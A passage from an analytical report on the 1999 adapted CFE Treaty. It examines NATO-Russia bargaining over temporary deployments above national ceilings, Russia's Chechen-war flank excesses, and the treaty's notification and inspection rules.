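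Some of these promises added little to the treaty. The governments promised never to exceed a ceiling by more than the exceptional allowance, which the treaty would have required anyway. The promise about headroom added almost as little, because under the text they later signed, a host could not exceed its ceiling until its headroom was full. If Poland had headroom for 230 tanks and its allies sent 459, the excess would be 229 with or without the promise.

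The promise about concurrent build-ups was closer to what Russia wanted, but NATO said only that it would "seek" to prevent potentially threatening ones. Dunay and Zellner dismiss the whole declaration as non-binding. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Russia wanted numerical limits rather than reassurances and still opposed the exceptional allowance.

NATO's best argument was that temporary deployments were a substitute for permanent bases. In a press statement the same day, NATO (1998) offered to renounce additional permanent stationing "provided that we have flexibility in emergency situations". An alliance that keeps few forces in its exposed member states has to be able to send reinforcements quickly. If Russia had won both a ban on bases and a tight limit on reinforcement, NATO would have had trouble defending Poland. To Moscow, though, the exchange looked uneven,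 because NATO was offering a declaration of intent about bases and asking for a treaty right to reinforce in return.

Russia also had little time left, because it wanted the main issues resolved before the three countries joined NATO in the spring. In a foreign ministry statement that its ambassador sent to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Russia warned that enlargement without a deal would destroy the balance on which the 1990 treaty rested (Sidorov, 1999, *Lettre datée du 6 janvier 1999*). It threatened to call an extraordinary conference of the parties and to take other steps to defend its interests. The three countries joined on 12 March 1999 without a deal. By the end of the month NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, over Russia's strong objections.

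### The settlement of 30 March 1999

Russia signed the preliminary agreement on 30 March all the same. It accepted every instrument in NATO's proposal, including the exceptional allowance, and the Arms Control Association reports that the agreement expressly permitted simultaneous exceptional deployments. In return, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia promised to lower their territorial ceilings by the end of 2002 or 2003. Their pledges, which the OSCE published with the signed Agreement that November, would have changed the ceilings as follows:

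| State | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery pieces | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 957 to 795 | 1,367 to 1,252 | 767 to 657 | 387 |
| Hungary | 835 to 710 | 1,700 to 1,560 | 840 to 750 | 355 |
| Poland | 1,730 to 1,577 | 2,150 to 1,780 | 1,610 to 1,370 | 763 |
| Slovakia | 478 to 323 | 683 to 643 | 383 (no cut) | 195 |

The cuts come to 1,700 weapons. Boese notes that they would have required these countries to destroy equipment, whereas NATO as a whole could meet its lower ceilings on paper. Each of the four had to keep part of its permitted equipment in storage. As some compensation for the cuts, the treaty let a state move one stored weapon into active units for every four it cut from its national ceiling. The Czech Republic, for example, could have had 754 tanks in active units, and about 40 more if it gave up 162 from its overall ceiling.

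All four states reserved the right to host the full exceptional deployment on top of the lower ceilings. *A CFE-szerződés adaptálása* (Osváth 2001), published in a Hungarian foreign policy journal, describes the pledges to cut ceilings as an important condition for the acceptance of that allowance. The Czech and Hungarian cuts would take effect only after a "successful and satisfactory conclusion" of the adaptation process, and the Polish cut depended on restraint by Poland's neighbours.

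Seven states promised not to raise their ceilings, which removed another part of Kuznetsov's sum. The promise ruled out increases of 150 tanks, 250 ACVs and 100 artillery pieces each for Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Belarus gave up a planned increase of 20 percent. Germany also joined the freeze, and Dunay and Zellner think this mattered politically because an old NATO member was accepting the same restriction as the new ones.

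The same authors estimate that the cuts and the freeze together offset "a good half" of the flexibility that NATO had obtained. For the three new members the proportion was slightly lower, at 48 percent. Three exceptional deployments and three full ceiling increases would have allowed 6,306 weapons above the 1999 ceilings, but the freeze removed 1,500 of these and the cuts another 1,505.

A comparison with Russia's offer of October 1998 is more revealing. The first row of this table gives the most by which the three countries together could have exceeded their old ceilings after making the promised cuts. The second gives the excess under Russia's offer of a doubled basic deployment in each country, with no cuts:

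| | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional deployments after the cuts | 937 | 1,544 | 820 |
| Russia's offer of October 1998 | 918 | 1,446 | 840 |

The two are within 7 percent of each other in every category. Russia had accepted exceptional deployments in principle, and the result was very nearly the maximum it had said it could accept. NATO kept its full allowance. President Clinton, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *CFE Treaty Discussions* (1999), said the deal would ensure that the alliance's new members were "full military partners".

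### Poland's tanks

Poland was the hardest state to persuade. Germany first suggested that Poland limit its exceptional deployments, but the United States objected and preferred a cut in the ceiling. Poland agreed only after Belarus dropped its planned increase and Russia said it did not want to station more forces in Kaliningrad or Pskov.

For tanks, the result was:

| | Ceiling | With an exceptional deployment |
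|---|---|---|
| After the full increase in NATO's proposal | 1,880 | 2,339 |
| At signature in 1999 | 1,730 | 2,189 |
| After the promised cut | 1,577 | 2,036 |

The final maximum of 2,036 is 306 more than the old ceiling of 1,730, and 306 is twice the basic allowance, as in Russia's offer. Poland's cut of 153 tanks equals one basic allowance, so a basic deployment would have brought the country back to 1,730. The match may be a coincidence, since Poland's cuts in ACVs and artillery do not equal the allowances for those categories.

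Germany's suggested limit on deployments in Poland could have produced the same maximum. If Poland had kept its ceiling of 1,730 tanks and agreed to exceed it by no more than 306, the total would also have been 2,036. With the Polish army at full strength, the German approach would have meant 1,730 Polish tanks and 306 allied ones, and the American approach 1,577 Polish and 459 allied. The United States thus protected the size of the reinforcement by reducing the number of tanks the Polish army could have.

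Poland was planning to reduce its army anyway. It pledged to have no more than 1,577 tanks by the end of 2001, two years before its ceiling was due to fall to the same number. If the ceiling had stayed at 1,730, allies could have kept 153 tanks in Poland permanently and raised that number to 612 in a crisis. Lowering the ceiling removed the 153 permanent places and left the 459 temporary ones. This was a real gain for Russia, although the agreement still allowed the full temporary deployment that Russia had opposed for nine months.

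The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland also promised to measure exceptional deployments from their actual holdings until the adapted treaty entered into force. Russia considered this important because the ceilings would remain much higher in the meantime. The promise was a political declaration of the same rule that Germany had failed to get into the treaty.

### Kaliningrad, Pskov and the Duma's conditions

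In return, Russia promised "due restraint" in Kaliningrad, which lies between Poland and Lithuania, and Pskov, which borders Estonia and Latvia. It said that in the present situation it had no plans to station substantial additional combat forces there permanently. The wording echoes NATO's 1997 pledge about its new members. Like NATO, Russia kept the right to send reinforcements, "including temporary deployments".

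The two pledges rested on different legal limits. NATO's reinforcements in Poland could exceed the ceiling by at most 459 tanks. Russia needed no allowance to move its tanks to Kaliningrad or Pskov, because it had refused NATO's proposal for a separate ceiling on Kaliningrad and both regions lay outside the area of its subceiling. Poland therefore had good reason to make its restraint depend on Russia's.

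Once the deal was done, Russia tried to give more weight to the promises NATO had made in December 1998. According to Osváth, Russia had seemed to attach little importance to them at first. It then insisted that the Final Act, the political document accompanying the Agreement, refer to them, and later it wanted the whole text of NATO's statement annexed. NATO refused. In the Final Act, the thirty states merely "have taken note" of the statement and the commitments in it.

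When Russia ratified the Agreement in 2004, the State Duma issued a declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, listing circumstances that might threaten Russia's supreme interests and justify measures affecting the treaty itself. These included NATO failing to keep its promises of December 1998, the Central European states failing to cut or freeze their ceilings, and the "simultaneous or subsequent use" of temporary deployments in a manner inconsistent with the Agreement's goals. Russia had accepted in 1999 that several countries could host exceptional deployments at once, but its parliament was now warning that it might treat such deployments as grounds for no longer observing the treaty's limits.

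## Who judged whether an excess was justified

An exceptional temporary deployment, the larger of the two allowances, required "exceptional circumstances". The articles of the adapted treaty do not define the phrase, give examples, or set a threshold such as an armed attack or a declared emergency. The host and the states sending the equipment would have decided for themselves whether their situation qualified.

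NATO promised in December 1998 that such deployments would not be routine. This would rule out an annual exercise, but it did not specify how serious a crisis had to be to justify a deployment.

Governments could easily disagree about whether an excess was justified. In May 1999 American F/A-18 aircraft moved to the Hungarian air base at Taszár to join NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. Wilcox's dissertation on Russian policy towards the treaty, *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2020), reports that Russia's foreign ministry called this a violation of NATO's commitments, including the declaration of December 1998. Article VII would not have applied, because the territorial ceilings did not cover aircraft. But if NATO had sent 400 tanks to Hungary for the same campaign, it is hard to imagine Russia accepting that the circumstances justified them.

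### A conference without a vote

Under Article XXI, paragraph 1 bis, in the text published by the OSCE, the Netherlands, as depositary, had to convene a conference of all the parties within seven days of notice of a deployment above the basic figures. The conference could last up to 48 hours, or longer if every party, including the host, agreed. The host and the deploying states had to "explain the nature of the circumstances" behind the deployment. The chairman of the Joint Consultative Group, the standing body in Vienna where the parties discuss compliance, had to inform two OSCE bodies of the situation.

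The other parties could question the explanation and object to it, but they could not vote on it, veto it or order the equipment out. The deployment could continue while they met.

Article V gave every party a veto over large permanent increases in territorial ceilings, but the negotiators did not include one over temporary excesses. Poland could temporarily exceed its ceiling by 459 tanks as long as an ally had tanks to send and Poland itself considered the circumstances exceptional.

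It is hard to think of a voting rule that both NATO and Russia would have accepted. When the agreement was signed, 19 of the 30 parties were NATO members, so the alliance could have approved its own deployments and condemned Russia's by majority vote. If decisions had required consensus, Russia could have blocked the reinforcement of Poland during a crisis with Russia.

The duty to explain still had some value, because a government with a weak reason would have had to present it to 29 others within days, and its neighbours would have learned something about its intentions before deciding how to respond. The main weakness was that they could respond in kind. If Poland declared exceptional circumstances, Belarus could do the same and host Russian tanks, and the treaty gave nobody the authority to rule that only one of them was justified.

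The host's judgment was not legally final, though. Another paragraph of Article XXI allows any state to call an extraordinary conference if it "considers" that exceptional circumstances relating to the treaty have arisen, which plainly leaves the judgment to that state. Article VII has no such wording, so a party could have argued that a host's circumstances were not exceptional and that the deployment was a breach.

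A state that objected to the excess would have had nowhere to obtain a ruling. The Joint Consultative Group could discuss the dispute, but it decides by consensus, so the host could have blocked any finding against itself. An extraordinary conference would have had to open within 15 days of the request and could have lasted three weeks. That would have allowed much more time for argument than 48 hours, but the conference would have had no power under Article XXI to end a deployment either.

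### "And" or "or"

The two articles that mention the seven-day conference differ on when it is required. Article VII, paragraph 1(B)(2), refers to a deployment that exceeds a territorial ceiling by more than 153 tanks, 241 ACVs "and" 140 artillery pieces, while Article XXI, paragraph 1 bis, uses "or".

Suppose that Hungary is at its ceiling of 835 tanks and hosts another 200 from its allies, with no excess of ACVs or artillery. The deployment needs exceptional circumstances, because it is above the basic allowance of 153 tanks. If "and" means that the excess must pass all three figures, Article VII does not require a conference. Article XXI does, because one figure is enough. The difference is larger in some other cases:

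| Excess over the ceiling | Conference if all three figures must be passed | Conference if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tanks only | No | Yes |
| 459 tanks, 723 ACVs, 140 artillery pieces | No | Yes |
| 154 tanks, 242 ACVs, 141 artillery pieces | Yes | Yes |

The negotiators can hardly have intended the stricter reading. Under it, a host could use its whole exceptional allowance of tanks and ACVs and avoid the conference by leaving one artillery piece out of the deployment, while a force about a third of the size would require a conference.

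Article VII, paragraph 2, which covers an exercise and a deployment taking place at the same time, also uses "or". If the two together put Hungary 200 tanks over its ceiling, any party could ask for a conference. It would be strange if the other parties could not ask for one when a deployment alone, which is the more serious case, put Hungary over by the same number.

The "and" may be left over from the sentence that grants the basic allowance, where it joins three separate limits. In any case, Article XXI separately instructs the depositary to convene a conference. The Netherlands, as depositary, could have complied with both articles by calling one whenever a deployment passed any of the three figures. A host that wanted to avoid explaining itself could have cited the "and", but the argument would have been weak.

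### The dated allowance of 1996

Article VII never took effect, so no state ever declared exceptional circumstances under it. The best evidence of how the parties treated an excess in an emergency comes from Russia, which exceeded its flank-zone limits during both of its Chechen wars.

The 1990 limits came fully into effect in November 1995, nearly a year into the first Chechen war. Russia was far above them in its flank regions. In the autumn of 1995, the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It* cited American government figures of 3,000 tanks, 5,500 ACVs and 3,000 artillery pieces there, where the limits would have allowed 700, 580 and 1,280 outside storage. Moscow said the war prevented it from making the cuts in the North Caucasus, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996).

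On 31 May 1996 the thirty parties to the CFE Treaty agreed on the Flank Document, which they annexed to the *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996). It allowed Russia to keep 1,897 tanks, 4,397 ACVs and 2,422 artillery pieces in the original flank zone until 31 May 1999. The White House's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997) notes that Russia had reported the same numbers for January 1996.

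By the deadline, Russia had to reduce its forces in that area to 1,800 tanks, 3,700 ACVs and 2,400 artillery pieces, a cut of 16 percent in ACVs but only 5 percent in tanks and 1 percent in artillery. It also had to meet the old limits of 1,300 tanks, 1,380 ACVs and 1,680 artillery pieces within a smaller flank zone, which no longer included the Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions or part of the Rostov region. The new map allowed more weapons near Russia's borders than the 1990 treaty had, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Russia Given 3 Years to Meet Limits on Arms*.

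This was a very different kind of exception from Article VII. All thirty parties had agreed to it in advance, so nobody had to decide later whether the circumstances were exceptional. For three years, anyone with Russia's data could tell whether Russia was within the agreed numbers, and everyone knew when those numbers would fall.

The United States did not accept that the arrangement had made the excess lawful. While the Flank Document was awaiting approval by all the parties, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told President Clinton that, legally, Russia still exceeded its maximum levels. In the American view, Russia's promise not to increase the excess did not release it from its existing obligations. This position let the allies tolerate the excess for a time without conceding that a war entitled Russia to it.

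The Flank Document also confirmed Russia's right to use the 1990 treaty's provisions on temporary deployment "to the maximum extent possible". In a statement recorded in the CFE Review Conference's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996), Russia reserved the right to use "other Treaty flexibilities" if those in the Flank Document had not taken effect by 31 May 1999. NATO's members replied that any flexibility had to stay within the legal framework that all thirty parties had agreed.

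### Over the limits before the second war

Russia missed the deadline. Boese reported in *Russian Compliance With CFE 'Flank' Limit in Doubt* that Russia had also failed to meet earlier interim limits. On 1 June 1999, the day after the deadline, NATO called on all parties to meet their obligations, but official evidence came only with a data exchange a month later.

Russia's own figures of 1 July confirmed the excess. Wilcox puts it at 260 tanks, 1,500 ACVs and 200 artillery pieces. Adding these to the limits then in force gives the approximate holdings in the second row:

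| Russia's revised flank zone | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in force from 31 May 1999 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Holdings, 1 July 1999 | 1,560 | 2,880 | 1,880 |
| Limits in the adapted treaty | 1,300 | 2,140 | 1,680 |
| Holdings, end of 2001 | 1,294 | 2,044 | 1,557 |

Russia was already over its limits in July, before the second Chechen war began, so the war cannot explain that excess. Fighting broke out in neighbouring Dagestan in August and spread to Chechnya in the autumn. The fighting does explain why the excess grew. By October Russia had 3,534 ACVs in the area, about 650 more than in July.

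Russia also exceeded the higher ACV limit of 2,140, which the parties had agreed in March for the adapted treaty. The United States responded to the July data by saying it "expected all states-parties to comply", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Not in Compliance With CFE Flank Limits*.

### How Russia justified the excess

In early October 1999 Russian defence officials admitted that their forces in the Caucasus were over the limits. On 12 October a foreign ministry spokesman, Vladimir Rakhmanin, said the deployments had a "temporary and perforce character". The Arms Control Association's *Russia Admits CFE Violation* (1999) quotes this phrase from the Russian news agency Itar-Tass, and Wilcox translates it as "temporary and forced".

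This sounds like a claim to the right of temporary deployment, but Rakhmanin did not cite the treaty's provisions on it in either version. Four days earlier, the US State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, had rejected such a defence, saying that the excess was "not a matter of a temporary deployment" of the kind the treaty allowed. In the same remarks, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Alleges Russian CFE Treaty Violations in Chechnya* (1999), he said that Russia had been over the flank limit "for a long time" and was "many, many hundreds" of ACVs above it.

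Rubin's point about time is weaker than his point about numbers, since the 1990 treaty did not say how long a temporary deployment could last. The numbers are decisive because even if Russia had claimed in July the largest temporary increase the treaty allowed one state in the flank zone, it would still have been over the limits by 107 tanks, 1,259 ACVs and 60 artillery pieces, so invoking the right would have drawn attention to how far Russia had exceeded it.

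The one other legal route under the Flank Document was to take over part of neighbouring states' quotas with their consent. Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, ruled this out on 15 November. Georgia's whole quota of 220 ACVs would in any case have covered only a small part of the gap.

Russia relied instead on a promise by Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, who pledged on 1 November 1999 to remove the excess weapons as soon as the situation allowed. According to a senior Russian diplomat quoted by Wilcox, Putin also said that Russia "was fully observing" the treaty and the flank agreements. Russia could not have been fully observing them if it had excess weapons to remove. The same diplomat wrote that the other parties had expressed "complete understanding" of Russia's actions, which is hard to reconcile with Rubin's remarks.

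The promise set no date, and Russia would decide when its condition was met. In this respect it was weaker than the 1996 terms. But it was included in the Final Act that accompanied the adapted treaty, where Russia reaffirmed its commitment to meet all its obligations, particularly on the flank. Russia also offered extra information, and extra inspections once it could guarantee the inspectors' safety.

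Russia did later assert a right of temporary deployment, when it no longer needed one. Dunay's *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* quotes an Interfax report of 11 January 2002 in which Russia gave figures that were all below the new limits and said it could also temporarily deploy 153 more tanks and 140 more artillery pieces. It left out ACVs, in line with the adapted treaty's bar on exceeding the ACV limit.

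If the adapted treaty had been in force in October 1999, it would not have done much more to justify Russia's excess. The allowance for exceptional circumstances did not apply to the flank area, so Russia would have been 1,394 ACVs over a limit that it could not exceed even temporarily. The seven-day conference would not have met, because it applied to deployments above a territorial ceiling and the flank limit was a subceiling. Russia, the only state that did exceed its limits in a war, would therefore have had no duty to explain itself there, and another party would have had to call an extraordinary conference.

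### How NATO responded

NATO's governments had no vote on Russia's justification, but they could refuse to ratify the new treaty. On the day of signature, Clinton said he would send it to the Senate only when Russia had reduced its forces "to the flank levels set forth in the adapted Treaty" (*CFE Treaty Amended Against Background of War in Chechnya*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). That meant a limit of 2,140 ACVs, although the limit in force was still 1,380.

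In March 2000 Putin, by then acting president, said that Russia would comply "gradually", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Pledges CFE Compliance* (2000). In May NATO's foreign ministers noted Russia's assurance that the breach was temporary. They asked for as much information as possible in the meantime and said, without setting a deadline, that Russia had to return to the limits "if entry into force is to be possible".

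Russia regularly informed the Joint Consultative Group about its excess during the war in Chechnya. At the end of 2001, it reported that it was back under the limits. Other parties asked to verify this on the ground, but Dunay wrote about a year later that Russia had allowed no inspections there. He added that inspections would probably have put the inspectors at risk.

At their Prague summit in November 2002, NATO leaders called on Russia to meet its commitments concerning Georgia and Moldova but no longer mentioned Chechnya. Dunay takes this as indirect recognition that Russia was complying, and concludes that the war in Chechnya was no longer a good reason to withhold ratification.

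In strict legal terms, the excess had not ended. The adapted treaty was not in force, so the ACV limit was still 1,380, and Russia's 2,044 ACVs exceeded it by 664. Dunay observes that the parties had accepted the new rules in practice.

### Did the limits work?

One view is that the treaty's limits did constrain Russia. Russia reported the excess in its own data and did not claim that the war had freed it from the treaty. It promised to come back under the limits and, by its own figures, did so. The tank and artillery limits for the revised zone did not change, and Russia met them about two and a half years late. Some of the equipment would probably have left anyway as the heaviest fighting ended. But Russia finished with 1,294 tanks against a limit of 1,300, which suggests that its planners were working to the treaty's limits. Someone could also have chosen the figures to fit, and without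 inspections in Chechnya the other parties could not rule that out.

The opposite view is that the limits failed, because the parties kept changing them to suit Russia. In 1996 they set the temporary limits at whatever Russia then had and took several regions out of the zone. In 1999 they raised the ACV limit by 55 percent. *Russia and the CFE Treaty*, published by the Berlin research centre BITS, notes that Russia did not at first comply even with this larger limit. A state has little reason to comply quickly if it expects its limits to be loosened once it has exceeded them for long enough.

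This criticism fits 1996 better than 1999. The temporary limits of 1996 exactly matched Russia's holdings. The 1999 ACV limit of 2,140 was about 740 below what Russia had in the zone that July, so Russia had to make real cuts to meet it. There was also a case for changing the limits. Albright explained in a 1997 letter that NATO did not accept all of Russia's claims about its security, but did accept that the new borders and the low ACV limit raised legitimate questions. The US State Department's *Adapted CFE Treaty Addresses NATO and Russian Security Concerns* (1999) openly defended the "additional flexibility" for Russia as part of a bargain that also required it to reduce its forces abroad.

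In July 1999 Russia had 1,500 more ACVs than the old limit allowed. By the end of 2001 it had removed about 840 of these, and the higher limit covered the remaining 660. Reductions therefore closed roughly 56 percent of the gap, or 69 percent if measured from the wartime level of October 1999. The limits constrained Russia, but they would not have brought it into compliance on ACVs unless the other parties had also agreed to raise them.

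Much of the pressure on Russia came from outside the treaty's procedures. Russia wanted the adapted treaty in force, and NATO's members could withhold their ratifications until Russia reduced its forces. Once they had ratified, they could not have used that threat again. In a later emergency, they would have had the Joint Consultative Group, an extraordinary conference and, for the largest deployments, 48 hours of explanation.

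## What had to be reported and inspected

A state that exceeded its territorial ceiling under Article VII would not have needed permission, but it would have had to keep the other parties informed and, after a few weeks, let inspectors see the equipment. Section XVIII of the Protocol on Information Exchange contains the reporting rules, and Section IX of the Protocol on Inspection contains the rules for visits. Both protocols are part of the adapted treaty, and Lachowski notes that they fill some 80 of the Agreement's 108 pages.

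### Notice of exercises and deployments

In the text published by the OSCE, the host had to notify all other parties at least 42 days before an exercise put it above its territorial ceiling. It had to give the name and purpose of the exercise, the states taking part, the number of weapons involved, the number above the ceiling, the coordinates of the area, and the dates on which the excess would begin and end. Each visiting state had to send its own notice by the same deadline, listing its weapons, its units and the bases they came from. If anything changed, the host and visiting states had to correct their figures by the day the excess began.

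For a temporary deployment, the host could send its first notice on the day the excess began. A six-week wait would have made the allowance useless in a crisis. Even so, some other movements had looser deadlines:

| Change | Latest notice to the other parties |
|---|---|
| Permanent increase in a territorial ceiling | 90 days before |
| Exercise above the ceiling | 42 days before |
| Temporary deployment above the ceiling | The same day |
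| Peace operation | 5 days after the deployment starts |
| Change of 30 tanks, 30 ACVs or 10 artillery pieces within the ceiling | 5 working days after |

In its first notice of a deployment, the host had to identify the operation and give its purpose, expected duration and area, the states involved, and how far the deployment exceeded the ceiling. Each sending state had to report how many of its own weapons were above the ceiling and where they were. Within 21 days, the host had to update its notice and add the area's coordinates, and each sending state also had to report the total number of weapons it had sent, how long it expected them to stay, and the names and home bases of its units.

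After that, updates were due every 90 days until the excess ended. Between updates, a state had to send a new notice within five days if its numbers had grown by a total of 30 tanks, 30 ACVs or 10 artillery pieces. It could therefore add 29 tanks without reporting them until the next update. The host also had to announce when it was back within its ceiling.

The host had to give a further notice if the excess exceeded any one of the three basic figures. Section XVIII joins the figures with "or", as Article XXI does, which is another reason to think that the "and" in Article VII was a drafting error.

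### The explanatory report

The host and the senders also had to give the Joint Consultative Group an explanatory report on any exercise or deployment above a ceiling. For a deployment, they had to submit the report no later than the detailed notice, which was due by day 21, and update it every two months. Article VII does not list what the report had to contain.

This report mattered most when the treaty did not require the seven-day conference. For a state hosting 100 extra tanks, it was the main explanation the treaty required. Russia would also have had to report to the Joint Consultative Group if it had deployed 100 of its own tanks above the limit in its flank area.

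The Joint Consultative Group had to "receive and consider" the reports. Delegates could ask questions, but the host state could block any finding against itself, as states could in other disputes before the Group.

### Inspection of a designated area

The 1990 treaty already provided for four basic types of inspection, including declared-site and challenge inspections, according to an American analysis, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*. A state could not refuse an inspection at a declared site, which is a base or depot listed in its annual data. However, a visiting brigade might well be camped somewhere else. A challenge inspection could cover such places, but the host could refuse it.

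The adapted treaty added the inspection of a designated area, which was available only when a state had temporarily exceeded a territorial ceiling or subceiling. Lachowski counts it among the most important innovations in the treaty's transparency rules. It was much larger than a challenge inspection:

| | Challenge inspection | Designated-area inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Could the host refuse? | Yes | No |
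| Largest area | 65 square kilometres | 10,000 square kilometres |
| Longest time in the area | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Inspectors | Up to 9 | 20, or more if many states joined |
| Helicopter flights | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| Declared sites within the area | Excluded | Included |
| Counted toward the yearly quota | Yes | No |

Any party could join the team except the host and states with treaty equipment on the host's territory. Under the protocol, the team was expected to be multinational, with one state in charge. It could have up to 20 members, or five from the lead state plus one from each other state that wanted to join, whichever was greater. No state could send more than nine. Several NATO allies could therefore have joined a team visiting Hungary, but they could not have excluded Russia.

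The lead state had to give at least 36 hours' notice of the team's arrival. It did not have to name the area until after the team arrived, between one and 16 hours later. The host then had up to six hours to prepare and normally had to get the team to the area within nine hours of learning where it was, which left little time to hide a large force.

On arrival, the inspectors received a map and a briefing. The host had to say how many tanks, ACVs and artillery pieces were in the area and in the country as a whole, and explain any difference between the excess it had reported and the actual excess. The team could then split into up to four groups. Escorts could keep inspectors away from sensitive points, but had to declare any treaty-limited equipment there. Escorts could also keep inspectors out of buildings whose only doors were two metres wide or less, which is too narrow for a tank.

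An area of 10,000 square kilometres is more than a tenth of Hungary. To cover it in 72 hours, a team would have had to inspect about 139 square kilometres an hour, compared with less than three in a challenge inspection of the maximum size. Since inspectors could not have searched the whole area, they would have checked the host's figures at places they chose.

For deployments, at least a quarter of the designated area had to lie within the area that the host had notified. The rest could lie outside it, which let inspectors look for equipment where the host had not reported any. But the rule also limited the designated area to four times the notified area, so a host that notified only 500 square kilometres would have limited the inspectors to 2,000. For exercises, the limit was twice the notified area, up to the same 10,000 square kilometres. The protocol set a minimum of 1,000 square kilometres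 for exercises but none for deployments.

The host could delay an inspection in a case of force majeure, meaning events beyond its control, but it had to explain the reasons in detail and estimate how long the delay would last. A government fighting a war in the area would presumably have used this clause.

### The earliest inspection dates

The first inspection depended on the kind of activity and, for deployments, on its size. The table counts days from the start of the excess:

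| | First inspection | Second | Third | Later inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise that keeps the host over its ceiling for more than 21 days | Day 7 | Day 60, if the excess lasts more than 42 days | Day 150 | Every 90 days |
| Basic temporary deployment | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Every 90 days |
| Exceptional temporary deployment | Day 27 | Day 75 | Day 180 | Every 90 days |

These are the earliest dates on which the host had to accept a team. A basic deployment could avoid the inspections if the states involved had properly declared all the equipment at its temporary location.

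An exceptional deployment could be three times as large as a basic one, but inspectors could make their first visit only three days sooner. They could make the second visit 15 days sooner, and the third fell on the same day in both schedules. As a result, the schedule for the larger deployments had the longest gap between visits, 105 days, for no obvious military reason.

Exercises received their first inspection much earlier, probably because the other parties would have known the plans for six weeks. But states that wanted to take part in the inspection had to volunteer within a day of the host exceeding its ceiling. If a host announced a 20-day exercise that then ran longer, other states might not have volunteered, because an exercise of the announced length required no inspection.

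A government had some reason to call an exercise a deployment, because doing so would have avoided the 42 days' notice and the inspection on day 7. Article VII does not define either activity and distinguishes them only by the 42-day limit on exercises. Other parties could have challenged the label in the Joint Consultative Group, but by then the equipment would have been in place.

### Hungary with 300 extra tanks

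Suppose that Hungary is at its ceiling of 835 tanks and receives 200 from Germany and 100 from the United States. The total is 1,135. The excess of 300 is above the basic allowance and within the exceptional one, so the schedule for exceptional deployments applies:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hungary reports an excess of 300 tanks, with the purpose, expected duration and area. Germany reports its 200 tanks and the United States its 100. |
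| By 7 | The conference of the parties opens. |
| By 9 | States that want to join the first inspection say so. |
| By 12 | They meet to choose a lead state and agree on the team. |
| By 21 | Hungary gives the coordinates. Germany and the United States name their units and home bases. All three submit the explanatory report. |
| 25 or 26 | The lead state announces the team's arrival. |
| 27 | The first inspection can begin. |
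| 75 | The second inspection can begin. |
| About 82 | The three states update the explanatory report. |
| 90 or 111 | They update their notices. |
| About 143 | They update the explanatory report again. |
| 180 | The third inspection can begin. |

The notices could be due for an update on either of two dates because Section XVIII does not specify whether the 90 days run from the start of the excess or from the detailed notice on day 21.

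The other parties might have had a hint before day 0. If the German tanks travelled by rail through the Czech Republic and Slovakia, Germany had to report the transit on the day they entered the Czech Republic. Germany had to mention tanks in that first notice but could wait up to five days to give their number and destination, by which time the train would probably have reached Hungary.

On day 0 the other 27 governments would learn the size and stated purpose of the deployment, and by day 21 they would know which units had come. Their inspectors could first see the tanks in Hungary on day 27 or soon after. If all 27 states joined, the inspection team would have 31 members. It would have up to a day to reach the area and 72 hours there, so it would finish by about day 31. Its findings could not become public without the lead state's consent.

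From then until day 75, the other parties would again depend mainly on what Hungary, Germany and the United States told them. If Germany sent 20 more tanks on day 40, it would not have to report them yet. If it sent another 15 on day 50, the increase would reach 35 and a notice would be due by day 55.

### Strengths and weaknesses

Mistakes were easier to find because both host and sender had to report. If Germany and the United States deployed tanks to Hungary, their figures had to add up to Hungary's. If Hungary reported 250 tanks and its allies 300, any party could ask why. The ordinary data could be checked in a similar way, because every three months each state had to report how much equipment it had in each country, and each host had to report everything on its territory.

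The method is much weaker if three governments agree to give the same false figures, as allies in a crisis could easily have done. The sender's notice of home bases gave some protection, because other states could inspect those bases too. Russia could have asked to inspect the German base that the tanks had left, and Germany could not have refused as long as it had inspections left in its yearly quota. The escorts there had to explain where any missing tanks were, when they had left and when they would return. With 36 hours' notice, inspectors could have been in Germany by about day 23, before anyone could demand to see the tanks in Hungary. This would not have worked for tanks shipped from the United States, because those tanks had no home base in the treaty area.

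When a state exceeded a subceiling with its own forces, only that state reported it, so Russia would have sent all the notices about extra Russian tanks in its flank area. The treaty partly compensated for this by requiring Russia to accept up to six additional inspections of declared sites there each year, at the inspecting states' expense.

The delay before the first inspection is harder to defend. The adapted treaty's preamble lists "eliminating the capability for launching surprise attack" among its aims, and an attacker would not need 27 days. A deployment that ended on day 26 would have avoided this kind of inspection. Other parties could have requested a challenge inspection sooner, but the host could have refused. It would then have had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the place contained no treaty-limited equipment. Hungary could not honestly have given that assurance about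 a site holding German tanks.

The negotiators also removed one quicker way to inspect a deployment. Inspectors who found more than 12 tanks missing from a base could normally visit them at a temporary location within 60 kilometres as part of the same inspection, but not if the tanks had moved into the area notified for a deployment above the ceiling. The delay was therefore probably deliberate, since a government that has called in allies against a neighbour has good reason not to want that neighbour's officers counting the allies' tanks as they arrive.

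Other governments also had sources of warning besides inspections. According to the American analysis of the 1990 protocol, inspections worked together with data exchanges and "national technical means of verification", which include satellites. Three hundred tanks arriving in Hungary would have been hard to miss. In the first weeks, the notices would have been more useful than the inspections, because other governments would have learned from them where to look, and the host would have committed itself to a figure that inspectors could later check.

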